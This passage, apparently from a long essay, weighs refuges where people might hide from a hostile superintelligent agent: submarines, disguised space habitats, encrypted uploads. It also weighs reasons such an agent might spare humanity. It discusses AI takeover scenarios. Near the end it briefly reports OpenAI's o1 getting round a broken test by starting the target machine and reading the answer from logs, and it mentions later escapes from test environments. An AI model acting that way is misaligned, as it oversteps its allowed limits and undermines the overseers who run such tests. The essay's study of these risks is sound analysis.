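UA.News' *HMS Vengeance completes record 217-day underwater patrol*, relaying The Guardian, says that the submarine's class was designed for voyages of three to four months, so the crew stored food in the corridors. They could not resupply without revealing their position, and they could receive messages but not send any. Mediafax's *Un submarin nuclear a petrecut 217 de zile în adâncuri* adds that families could write up to 120 words a week, and that the navy could hold back upsetting news. A refuge could also receive messages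 without sending any, if its people were willing to trust those messages.

UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record breaking submarine patrols* explains that when one submarine is stuck in a delayed refit, the others have to stay out longer. The record patrols are therefore partly a result of the submarines' dependence on docks. A refuge would either have no dock to return to or have one that the agent could watch.

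### How to find something under water

Submarines are detected mainly by sound, because light and most radio waves fade quickly in water, while low-frequency sound can cross an ocean. Listening devices pick up the noise of pumps, propellers and other machinery, and navies have responded by making submarines very quiet. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, making a submarine 100 times quieter cuts a hydrophone's detection range to a tenth, for example from 50 km to 5 km, and the area it covers to a hundredth.

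Active sonar can detect even a silent hull by sending out sound pulses and listening for the echo. Navies use it sparingly because the pulses reveal the searcher's position to enemy submarines. An agent hunting an unarmed refuge would not have to worry about this, but it would need a lot of power. An echo weakens with roughly the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range takes about 16 times as much power.

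Other signs are fainter:

- **Magnetism.** A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the effect falls with the cube of distance. A sensor that works at 500 metres would have to be 1,000 times more sensitive to work at 5 km. Titanium hulls avoid most of the problem.
- **Wakes.** A moving submarine disturbs the water above and behind it, and radar might pick this up from orbit. The disturbance shrinks with depth and at low speed. A refuge that stays still leaves no wake.
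- **Heat.** Suppose a seabed refuge gives off 1 megawatt. If a current carries 250 cubic metres of water past it every second and the heat mixes in evenly, the water warms by about a thousandth of a degree. Nobody could see this from the surface, but a sensor drifting close by might notice the plume before it mixed.

As with Jebari's bunker, the people and paperwork may be easier to trace than the submarine itself. Fakti says that analysts worked out the 217-day estimate for HMS Vengeance from public photographs and the dates when observers saw it leave and return, without knowing where it had been. An agent with access to shipyard accounts and medical files would know far more, such as how much food was on board and therefore roughly when the crew would have to surface.

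### Whether the sea is becoming transparent

Some researchers think submarines will not stay hidden for much longer. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, even allowing for better ways to hide. They expected this to come from combining data from many kinds of sensor and using software to find faint patterns in it.

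The search for the Argentine submarine ARA San Juan gives some idea of what such a network could do. When the submarine sank in November 2017, hydrophones meant for detecting nuclear tests recorded the event from thousands of kilometres away, but nobody recognised the signal until analysts went back through the recordings. An agent could do the same on a larger scale by applying a new method to every archived recording. A refuge that went undetected in 2026 might then be found in 2046 from the same data.

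Underwater drones are also improving. Case's *Robot prepares to explore 11km under the sea* describes Deep Venture, an uncrewed vehicle that weighs about 250 kg, works without a cable and can withstand the pressure at 11,000 metres. In June 2026 it photographed the seabed near Bermuda from about 6,000 metres down.

A rough calculation shows what a fleet of drones could do. For a random search, the chance of finding a refuge in time t is

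1 − e^(−nvwt/A),

where n is the number of drones, v their speed, w the width of the strip each one searches and A the area of the sea. Suppose each drone travels at 10 km an hour and detects a refuge up to 1 km away on either side. In a year it searches about 175,000 square kilometres out of 361 million. Ten thousand drones would then have a 99% chance of finding a given refuge within a year. If they weighed as much as Deep Venture, all of them together would weigh 2,500 tonnes, a sixth of HMS Vengeance.

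The result depends heavily on the detection range. If a drone detects a refuge only within 50 metres, the chance of finding it falls to about 22% a year, and less if the drones also have to search at many depths. No current drone could run for a year without recharging. But these limits depend on the searcher's resources, which would be very large for an agent with the world's factories.

There is also good evidence that submarines can stay hidden. Britain has had at least one missile submarine at sea at all times for more than 57 years, and no country has publicly shown that it can track them routinely. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other. The wreck of the San Juan took a year to find, even though it lay still at about 900 metres and a recording of its loss guided the search. Drones also have trouble reporting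 back. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 km, which is within the range of delays for a radio signal to Mars.

Owen Cote, a submarine specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2019 that American missile submarines would remain very hard for rivals to find, partly because the United States and its allies have much better places for listening networks than their rivals do. This argument is sound for countries, but it would not apply to an agent that had taken over every coast and every existing network. A lead of a few years in technology can also be enough to track a submarine. In 1978 the American submarine USS Batfish followed a noisier Soviet missile submarine for more than six weeks.

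### Hiding in space

Space offers far more room than the sea, but a habitat there has to get rid of its heat by radiating it. The area of a perfect radiator facing empty space is

A = P/(σT⁴),

where P is the power, T is the radiator's temperature and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 280 K, about 7 °C, each square metre gives off 349 watts, so 1 megawatt takes about 2,900 square metres. That is not many people's heat. At the nearly 20 kilowatts per person that Turyshev calculates for a Mars town making its own equipment, 1 megawatt supports about 50.

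A radiator at this temperature emits most strongly at an infrared wavelength of about 10 micrometres. A survey telescope about as sensitive as NASA's WISE, which mapped the sky in infrared, could detect a 1-megawatt habitat from roughly 15 million km. A telescope like the James Webb Space Telescope could detect it from several hundred million km, but only if it were pointed at the right place for long enough.

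The habitat could use larger, colder radiators. At 70 K they would be almost invisible at 10 micrometres, but they would have to cover 0.73 square kilometres, and a telescope built for longer wavelengths could still find them. The habitat could also point its radiators away from the Earth, which would hide them from telescopes near the Earth but not from any on the far side of the habitat.

The better option is to make the habitat look like a rock. A dark sphere 30 metres across, at the Earth's distance from the sun, absorbs about 1 megawatt of sunlight and settles at about 280 K. It gives off the same heat whether it is solid stone or contains a habitat that runs on that sunlight. Astronomers have so far found only a small fraction of the natural objects of this size near the Earth, so a habitat disguised as one might go unnoticed for a while.

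The disguise is imperfect, because a hollow object weighs much less than a rock of the same size, so the pressure of sunlight pushes it off course more easily. This is partly how astronomers realised in 2020 that 2020 SO, a supposed asteroid, was a rocket stage from 1966.

Farther out, people could bury a reactor-powered habitat inside a cold body. An object 10 km across, at 40 times the Earth's distance from the sun, would give off only about 1.5% more heat than sunlight alone accounts for if 1 megawatt from the habitat spread evenly over its surface. An astronomer would probably attribute the extra heat to a slightly darker surface. This may be the best hiding place in the solar system for living people, although they would have to travel there and dig in unseen, then keep a reactor running indefinitely.

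Passing for an ordinary rock is no help, of course, if the agent is collecting rocks.

### Becoming very small

Turchin has also suggested uploading humans into tiny robots that live on a meteorite. He considers shrinking equivalent to moving far away, since both make people harder to notice.

The physics supports him. The distance at which a telescope can detect a warm object grows with the square root of the power the object gives off. A thousand uploads that each used 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, would give off 20 kilowatts. The survey telescope that can detect a 1-megawatt habitat from 15 million km would have to be within about 2 million km to detect them. If they ran a thousand times slower and used a thousandth of the power, it would have to be within about 70,000 km. If they ran on sunlight that the rock would have absorbed anyway, they would add no heat. A rock one metre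 across near the Earth's orbit absorbs about a kilowatt, which could run 50 uploads at full speed if none of it were wasted.

Running slowly is a disadvantage because a century outside would feel like five weeks to the uploads, while an agent running at its normal speed would have the whole century to look for them. The uploads would also have very little equipment for repairing radiation damage or moving out of the way. The larger problem is that anyone able to make uploads and the tiny machines to run them would probably be living at a time when advanced agents already existed.

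### How the odds change with time

A refuge with a 1% yearly chance of discovery has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. But there is no reason for the yearly chance to stay the same. It rises if the agent keeps improving its sensors and falls if the agent loses interest. The table shows how much these changes matter.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
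| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Stays at 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles every 20 years | 87% | 41% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Starts at 1% and halves every 20 years | 79% | 76% | 75% | 75% |

The rates are invented, but the last two rows would look similar with other starting points. A refuge that begins ten times better hidden is more likely to have been found after a century if the search keeps improving. In the last row, three refuges in four are never found, because the yearly risks shrink so quickly that they add up to a limited total.

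Concealment is therefore most useful when people need to hide for only years or decades. They might be waiting for a robot army to run down, or for the failure of an agent that still depends on human factories. A converted submarine suits this kind of threat fairly well. Even at a 1% yearly risk of discovery, it has a 95% chance of still being hidden after five years. By then its crew would be running out of food and spare parts, which would be a more urgent problem than discovery.

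People could stay hidden for centuries only if the agent searched for them less and less. It might decide that the remaining people are harmless, leave for somewhere with more resources, or be unable to keep its successors interested in the search. People in a refuge could encourage it to see them as harmless by staying few and quiet, but then they could never rebuild civilisation.

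## Virtual reality and simulated worlds

People who hide from a more capable agent may have to stay few and quiet for as long as it exists. A simulated world seems to avoid this problem, because a large society could in principle live inside a small machine. The idea has three different versions. Living people could spend their lives in virtual reality while machines look after their bodies. Uploads could live in a simulated world on hardware they control. Or the agent could keep people in simulations that it runs.

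The roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) described all three in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, although he was predicting the future of intelligence and not planning an escape. The magazine *Extropy* printed the essay in March 1993.

### Living people in virtual reality

Moravec begins with a harness that controls everything its wearer senses and measures everything the wearer does. A computer can then give the wearer a simulated body in a simulated place. Later, surgeons might connect the nerves directly to electronics. The person could then do without the harness, the sense organs and most of the body, leaving a brain on life support.

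Present technology is a long way from that. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes three people with paralysis who can move a cursor, at up to 8 bits per second, using a 1,024-electrode brain implant made by Neuralink.

Virtual reality could make a refuge bearable to live in. Jebari thought it would be very hard to find anyone willing to live underground permanently, but more people might agree to it if a bunk in a mine felt like a house by the sea. Virtual reality does not make a refuge any harder to find or destroy. A living brain still needs oxygen, food and warmth, and the equipment also needs power and repairs.

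People living in a simulated world inside a mine would still have to remember the mine. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, thinks it is probably desirable for people in simulated worlds to forget they are in one, so that they don't come to feel that nothing is real. In a refuge this would be dangerous, because people who have forgotten about the air supply can't repair it. They would have to leave all maintenance to robots, and so probably to an AI.

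### Uploads on their own hardware

In Moravec's account, people whose brains begin to fail gradually replace them with electronics, until no living tissue is left. The mind is then a pattern that can move from one machine to another. He expects these uploaded minds to live alongside AIs in a "cyberspace" where everyone trades for memory and computing time.

The essay *Why Civilization Goes Virtual* (2026) recommends such a life as protection. It starts from Bostrom's "black ball", a technology that makes it easy for one person to destroy civilisation. Even if each of 8 billion people had only a one in a trillion chance per year of triggering a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in a century would be 55%. The essay suggests moving most minds into software, where they could live without surveillance. They could act on the physical world only through robots, under slow procedures that require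 several independent minds to approve each action. Backups would allow a restart if something went wrong.

This plan protects people from other members of their own society. It would do less against an outside agent, which doesn't need anyone's approval to act. Rules that slow down a malicious insider would also slow down anyone trying to repair or defend the machines.

The futurist John Smart goes much further in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), which proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", becoming smaller, denser and more efficient until they end up in something like a black hole. *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) restates the idea that advanced intelligence everywhere may be fated to do this. Smart offers it as a possible reason why we have found no signs of other civilisations, not as a refuge.

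A black hole would make a strange refuge. In standard physics, anything that falls into the one at the centre of the Milky Way is destroyed within about a minute. Also, if advanced minds do tend to move into inner space, people who go there are following the agents they want to avoid. On Smart's theory, ordinary space would be safer once the agents had left it. He regards civilisations that stay there as developmental failures, but that may not matter to people who only want to survive.

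### People kept by a more capable agent

Moravec expects the superminds of the far future to think about humans about as often as we think about bacteria. But he argues that a powerful enough mind could remember a person in such detail that the person would be alive inside the memory. Some of these memories would be accurate and others fictional. The people in them would exist because the supermind was thinking about them, not because they had retreated there, and they would have no control over what happened next or when the supermind stopped thinking about them.

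Anyone who wants a superintelligence to serve all of humanity has to combine the values of people who disagree, and Yampolskiy thinks this may be impossible. He suggests giving each person a separate simulated universe adjusted to their values, so that people with incompatible ideas of a good world could each have the one they want. They could also visit each other or share a universe if they chose to.

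Yampolskiy's proposal assumes a well-aligned superintelligence that runs the physical world and divides resources among the simulated universes, and it leaves hardware security to future work. People would have little need to hide from such a superintelligence, while a hostile one would already have everyone inside its computers.

He also claims that if the AI running a personal universe failed, it would harm only that universe and its inhabitants, and humanity would be safe. This may be true while only a few people live in simulations and the AI cannot escape, but it is much less reassuring if nearly everyone lives in simulations.

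### Whether a simulation is only as safe as its hardware

The main objection to simulated refuges is a short argument:

1. A simulated world runs on physical hardware.
2. Whoever controls the hardware controls the world, and whoever destroys the hardware ends it.
3. So the simulation adds no safety beyond that of its hardware.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because a simulation needs chips or something equivalent, energy, and somewhere for its heat to go. It also needs spare parts, including the microchips that a small Mars colony could hardly make. A shortage of chips would threaten the hardware that uploads use to think.

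The second premise combines two claims, and both have exceptions. Destroying a machine ends the world on it only if no copy exists elsewhere. Whoever controls a machine can always switch it off, but encryption could prevent them from reading what is on it or changing it in a chosen way.

The conclusion follows if "hardware" means every machine that holds a copy. But a simulated refuge could still be safer than an ordinary one because machines that run uploads, unlike habitats that keep bodies alive, do not have to hold air or grow food and can sit in a vacuum.

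In one respect, the hardware that runs a simulated world is a worse refuge than a physical habitat. An agent that takes over the world's resources for its own computing would want a working computer with its own power supply, but would have little use for a vegetable garden, except perhaps for the land under it.

### Small size and low needs

Moravec estimated that fewer than 10^15 bits could encode a human brain. People deprived of all sensation begin to hallucinate within about half a day, so an upload would also need a simulated body and surroundings. He allowed a thousand times more storage for these, or 10^18 bits per person. A million people would need 10^24 bits, which would fit in about 2 kg of carbon if 100 atoms could store one bit, a figure he used elsewhere in the essay.

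Today's equipment is much heavier. Storing 10^18 bits for one person takes about 4,200 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which together weigh roughly 3 tonnes.

Moravec's estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much biological detail an upload needs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. At 100 atoms per bit, one mind would weigh between 10 micrograms and 22 tonnes.

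The estimates for computing speed vary just as widely, from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. The supercomputer El Capitan performs more than 1.5 × 10^18 and draws about 30 megawatts. At that efficiency, the lowest estimate comes to 20 kilowatts per upload, about the same as a resident of Turyshev's Mars town. The highest comes to about a million times humanity's present power use. A living brain manages on 20 watts, so much better hardware must be possible, but the idea that uploads need very little is a prediction about future computers. (If it is right, they would also be much easier to hide.)

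### Copies in many places

A small refuge is also easier to duplicate. Uploads could keep copies of themselves on Earth, on the Moon and inside several asteroids. If an agent destroyed one machine, the copies elsewhere would keep running, or someone could start a stored copy. A person restored from a year-old backup would lose a year of memories, which is far better than dying in a bombed bunker.

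Copies that run the same software are vulnerable to common-cause failure, because one successful break-in could work on all of them. Some copies could stay switched off and disconnected, so hostile software could not reach them through a network. But the device that switches them back on would have to detect whether the danger is over.

### Running faster

A computer can run a simulated mind faster or slower than a living one. At 1,000 times normal speed, the mind experiences 10,000 years during ten safe years outside. Moravec imagined hardware on which a second would feel like a year.

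| Speed of the simulation | Ten years outside feel like | A one-week repair outside feels like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times slower | 5 weeks | Under 2 hours |
| Normal | 10 years | 1 week |
| 1,000 times faster | 10,000 years | 19 years |
| One year per second | 316 million years | 600,000 years |

Running uploads faster than normal is the best reply to the objection that a simulated refuge would soon be found. If the agent has a 1% chance of destroying the hardware in any outside year, uploads running 1,000 times faster than normal have about a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years of their own time. A refuge running at normal speed would have almost no chance of lasting that long.

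Whether that counts as success depends on what people want from a refuge. If they care about how much life people experience, a short-lived refuge that runs fast could be excellent. If they want humanity to exist a million years from now, speed does not help directly, because the hardware still has to last that long.

Running the uploads faster might help indirectly, since they could spend 10,000 years thinking about how to defend themselves. But as with Vinge's fast minds, their experiments and robots would go no faster, and the agent could speed up its own thinking too. At 1,000 times normal speed, the same hardware would also use 1,000 times as much power and give off 1,000 times as much heat, so a telescope could detect it from about 32 times as far away.

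Moravec also noticed that distances seem to grow when minds speed up, because signals travel no faster. For uploads running at 1,000 times normal speed, a message that takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars would seem to take 2 to 15 days. Copies in different places would find it harder to coordinate and would soon have quite different memories.

### Computing on encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file before working on it. The host of a simulated world could read it at that point. Cryptographers have found a way to avoid this by computing on data that stays encrypted throughout.

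Suppose Ana wants a host to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. She adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 250 to the second, and sends 105 and 257. The host returns the total, 362. Ana subtracts 350, the sum of her secrets, and gets 12, and the host has learned nothing about her numbers.

Addition and multiplication together are enough for any computation, but it is much harder to encrypt numbers in a way that allows unlimited use of both than of only one. In 2009 the American computer scientist Craig Gentry described the first scheme that did so, an approach now known as fully homomorphic encryption. Each encrypted value in his scheme contains some random noise, which grows with every step and would eventually make the answer unreadable. Gentry had the host run the decryption procedure in encrypted form, which reduces the noise without revealing anything.

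In a refuge, the uploads would encrypt their whole world, including themselves. The host would run each step of the simulation without being able to tell which data encoded thoughts and which encoded the weather, so it could not search someone's memory for the location of another refuge or make a chosen person more obedient.

It could still switch the machine off, cut the power or damage the data at random. It could also save the encrypted world, restart it from an earlier moment or run several copies without anyone inside noticing. Other techniques can show that a host has run a program incorrectly, but the checker has to be somewhere the host does not control.

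If the only copy of the decryption key is inside the encrypted world, the host can't take it, but the people inside can't send a readable message or direct a robot either. If they keep a key outside for these purposes, the host may find it. Encryption also doesn't protect earlier copies of these people, and whoever scanned them had a readable one.

Computing this way is typically at least thousands of times slower. Even a thousandfold slowdown would cancel a thousandfold speed-up. An agent might also discover a flaw in the mathematics, since nobody has proved that the problems behind these schemes are as hard as they appear.

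Encryption therefore protects simulated people better against interrogation and manipulation than against death. It may even make death more likely if the host was keeping them alive to learn from them.

### What uploads give up

Yampolskiy considers it an advantage that software people are easier to modify, reset to earlier memories and back up. It is one in a cooperative world, but whoever captures the hardware can do the same things to them. An agent with an unencrypted upload could try a thousand approaches on a thousand copies and keep the one that worked, so refusing to talk would give an upload less protection than it gives a prisoner with a body.

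Backups make capture more likely. Suppose ten machines each hold a copy of the same person, and the agent has an independent 10% chance of capturing each machine. The chance that it captures all ten is one in ten billion, so the person will almost certainly survive somewhere, but the chance that it captures at least one is 65%. People who fear captivity more than death might reasonably want fewer copies.

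Uploads might not know if an agent had taken over their hardware and was holding them captive. Yampolskiy imagines simulations so good that nobody inside can tell them from physical reality. The agent could keep supplying convincing images of the stars outside and normal reactor readings. People in a bunker may also receive false messages, but they can go outside to check.

Fruit fly research gives a mild example of how quickly people find other uses for a brain map. In September 2026 scientists published a map of a male fly's nervous system. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that within days the software engineer Alex Wormuth had connected a simulation based on it to the video game Doom. Whenever the simulated fly took damage in the game, the program sent a pulse to two of the fly's dopamine-releasing cells. The map is not an upload, and there is little reason to think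 the program felt anything. But an uploaded person's file would be just as easy to copy, and that person would have no way to retrieve the copies.

Even a peaceful simulated world could be hard on humans if they had to share it with AIs. Moravec compares an uploaded human in such a world to someone in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Uploads would have to buy computing time to simulate their bodies, while their AI competitors would not. Uploads would be tempted to drop their bodies, and then to replace parts of their minds with better programs from the AIs, until they were no longer human. This is a form of economic displacement in which workers who cannot afford computing time stop running.

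### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has uploaded an animal, let alone a person. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces both a brain's behaviour and the internal causes of that behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly like that person. But it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary does not mention, because it contains no memory of the event.

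To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its connections and then build a working model. They have gone furthest with the map:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map at the level of individual connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *C. elegans* (a tiny worm) | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
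| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

The fly figures are for the male whose brain map was published in September 2026 and contains 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, and says that modelling the human brain remains out of reach. In the human sample, experts had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells, and each cell took more than three and a half hours.

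The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the raw images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or about 67 million 30-terabyte drives.

Simulating a brain requires more than a map of its connections. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, explains what researchers had to add to a map of a fly's brain for a model published in 2024. The map showed which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. The researchers used another model to predict the type of each connection, and gave every neuron the same electrical properties because nobody could measure them all. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the neuron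 that extends the fly's mouthparts. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that the claim was wrong because programmers had already written the walking and grooming into the virtual body, and the brain model mostly switched these routines on and off. Even random signals could have produced behavior that looked like a fly's. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, says a real upload would have to match the internal activity of a living brain and carry an individual's memories.

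According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That seems very optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues describe current mapping projects that aim to cover 2 to 3% of a mouse brain, and no one has yet recorded all the neurons of even a worm at once.

One team has already run a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion connections. It used 14,012 graphics processors and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that speed, an upload would experience only one to two months during ten years of safety. The model is also not a copy of any person's brain, because the team estimated its connections from brain scans that cannot show individual neurons.

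Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Progress could become much faster, because AI now does much of the neuron tracing that people used to do by hand. But if advanced AI solves the remaining problems, people may have to rely on one of the agents they want to escape to scan their brains.

### Whether the people would have survived

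Living people in virtual reality have clearly survived, at least as long as their brains work. It is less clear whether people survive being uploaded. If uploads are not conscious, a simulated city of them stores records of people but saves no one. If an upload is conscious but is a new person with someone else's memories, the refuge has created people without saving those who entered it.

Mapping a brain at this level of detail destroys it, because technicians preserve it chemically and cut it into extremely thin slices. Someone who enters the refuge this way has died unless the upload is the same person. Moravec's gradual replacement avoids a moment when the original dies and a copy begins, but nobody knows how to do it. Yampolskiy thinks people who keep their living bodies are likely to have stronger continuity of identity.

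A poor emulation could fail even if uploading works in principle. Some of the simpler models that Zanichelli and colleagues consider leave out the long-term changes in connections that store new memories. A person run on such a model might keep their old memories but be unable to form lasting new ones. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that researchers disagree about whether a faithful upload needs a close simulation of its original body. Some think it does because hormones affect mood and drives, while others reply that people lose limbs and receive cochlear implants without becoming someone else.

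People choosing a refuge can account for uncertainty about whether an upload is conscious and is the same person. Let i be the probability that it is both, u the chance that a refuge for uploads lasts, and b the chance that a refuge for living people lasts. For someone who wants to stay alive, uploading is the better choice only if i × u is greater than b. If u is 20% and b is 5%, i has to be above 25%. As long as scanning destroys the brain, one person cannot try both, but a group could upload some members and house the others in a refuge for living people.

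## Toleration: why a more capable agent might leave people alone

None of the refuges described so far could reliably keep out a very capable agent. A refuge may still survive if the agent has no reason to come, or has some reason to leave the people there alone. Toleration may be the only thing that could protect people for centuries, because an agent that kept searching would probably find them eventually.

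### A list from 1998

An early collection of reasons for toleration is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *List of Zone Barriers* (1998), a message to a transhumanist mailing list called Extropians. Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known writers who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, but he was much less sure of that at the time. The message gives 14 reasons why superintelligences might not interfere with humans, or might do so only to a limited extent. (The title refers to a Vinge novel in which superhuman thought is possible only at the fringes of the galaxy.) He hoped science-fiction writers would find the list useful, and he attached a rough likelihood to each reason. These four bear most on refuges:

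| Reason | What would happen | His likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage | Superintelligences find our universe inhospitable and easy to leave, so they go | Moderate |
| Compact | They give a quintillionth of their capacity to the species that created them | Low |
| Archive | People become superintelligent, but versions of their earlier selves keep running | Low |
| Simulation | Our world is a simulation, perhaps a test of whether enhanced minds are trustworthy, and its makers may not permit a superintelligence | Slightly plausible |

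Only leakage would leave a refuge in the physical world untouched. People would have to survive until the agents left our universe, and could then come out. But nobody knows of a way to leave it, and the agents might build a lot before they found one. Yudkowsky also linked leakage to what he called Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that the phrase could mislead. He had written about a singleton, a power with no outside competition. It could still choose to run a vicious competition inside its own territory, so an agent without rivals would not necessarily be gentle.

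The compact is based on game theory. One species in a quintillion might be able to check how earlier superintelligences behaved before it creates its own, and presumably it would hold back if they had behaved badly. Each superintelligence would then have a very small reason to treat its creators well. Even a quintillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 megawatts, enough for nearly 20,000 people at the rate Turyshev calculates for Mars. A quintillionth of the output of 100 billion suns would be more than 200 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

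The archive and the simulation offer less to people who want to look after themselves. The archive keeps them on hardware someone else runs. Yudkowsky expected that if our world is a simulation, its makers would end it, although he thought the people inside might "wind up Elsewhere".

Yudkowsky's web page *Singularity Analysis* (1998) asks whether superintelligences need atoms, whether they value humans and, if they do, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they need atoms and don't value humans, people die. If neither is true, they probably let people have all the computing capacity they want, or leave them alone. Yudkowsky said he had no idea which answers were right. He also thought a superintelligence would almost certainly drop arbitrary goals in favour of rational ones, but by 2024 he expected training to produce a jumble of uncontrolled goals. The page is still useful as a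 list of possible outcomes, but its judgments of how likely they are deserve little weight.

### How cheap people are to spare

An agent that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth. The Earth catches a share of the Sun's light equal to

πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)²,

where R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. With 6,400 km and 150 million km, this is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. People could live on much less:

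| What the agent leaves to people | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 terawatts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Enough to run 8 billion human bodies at 100 watts each | 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| A sealed town of 1,000, on Turyshev's figures for Mars | 19.5 megawatts | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

To spare the Earth, the agent would have to do more than leave a gap in the collectors. According to a comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, the Earth would also receive waste heat from the collectors. If that heat equalled the sunlight, the Earth would warm by roughly 50 °C, so the agent would have to build a heat shield.

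A more capable agent might also want the Sun's matter. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that mass is what an ideal computer needs. An agent that took the Sun apart would freeze the Earth unless it replaced the sunlight, but that would take little hydrogen. Fusing about 280 kg a second would supply as much light as the Earth gets now, and doing so for a billion years would use up four trillionths of the Sun.

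Delay is probably a bigger loss to the agent. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks pollution from very fast industrial growth is a more plausible danger to people than a shell around the Sun. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an agent down by about a month, and that killing humans would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. As a rough check, the expansion of the universe means that an agent that starts to spread a month late loses about 15 parts in a trillion of the volume it could have reached, which is within his range.

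Retreat makes people easier to leave alone. A surface-independent refuge does not need a livable Earth, so an agent could spare it just by building around it, without slowing down.

### Whether cheapness is enough

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, MIRI, 2024) argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because doing so would take a small share of its resources. Yudkowsky compares the agent to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. Earth's share of sunlight corresponds to $77 of that, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. On the same scale, the town of 1,000 would cost about a millionth of a cent, but an agent with no interest in people wouldn't give up even that.

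Some commenters disliked the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, although he chose the causes himself. Another suggested a different case, in which Arnault seizes a company that earns $77 a year and builds it into one that earns $170 billion, and the founder asks to keep the $77 as a pension. This request is easier to sympathize with because the founder wants only what they had before, but it still succeeds only if Arnault sympathizes.

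A refuge differs from both cases because an agent has to make an effort to take it apart. Soares says that a completely indifferent AI would harvest anything that holds more energy than it takes to collect. The Earth's plants and animals probably meet that condition easily. A small habitat inside a distant icy body might not be worth the trip for a long time, and an agent would probably use richer and nearer material first. But if the agent eventually uses all the matter it can reach, it will use the habitat too.

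People could also try to trade for their safety. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need 25 and 45 hours.

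The calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and it leaves out what the stronger country could do with the weaker one's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work many of them did was no longer worth the cost of their feed. People in a self-sufficient refuge would not need the agent to feed them, so even very small services from them might be worth having. But this would keep them safe only if the agent had no better use for the site.

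Yudkowsky also has to explain why any agent would want all the sunlight. He argues that if an AI company built an AI that went off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another. He also argues that training on hard problems teaches an AI to persist. In a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, the computer that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. o1 found a misconfigured part of the test system, started the target computer and read the answer from the logs. The escapes from test environments in 2026 are stronger examples. Finally, he argues that an AI with a hundred different goals probably has at least one with no upper limit.

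A commenter offers HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, as a counterexample to the idea that a capable AI must grab everything as fast as it can. Its developers trained it to maximise its chance of winning, and once it was sure to win, it did not finish the game quickly. When they penalised long games, it either played as before or played worse. HexHex still won its games, however, so the example offers little reassurance to a weaker party.

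### Whether slight concern could save people

Christiano thinks an AI might kill people for their resources out of complete indifference, but he considers other causes of death more likely because such indifference would be unusual. Humans spend far more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year, on many things they care about only slightly, such as protecting the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI's preferences may form in as messy a way as human preferences do, and it might care a little about the civilisation that made it. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

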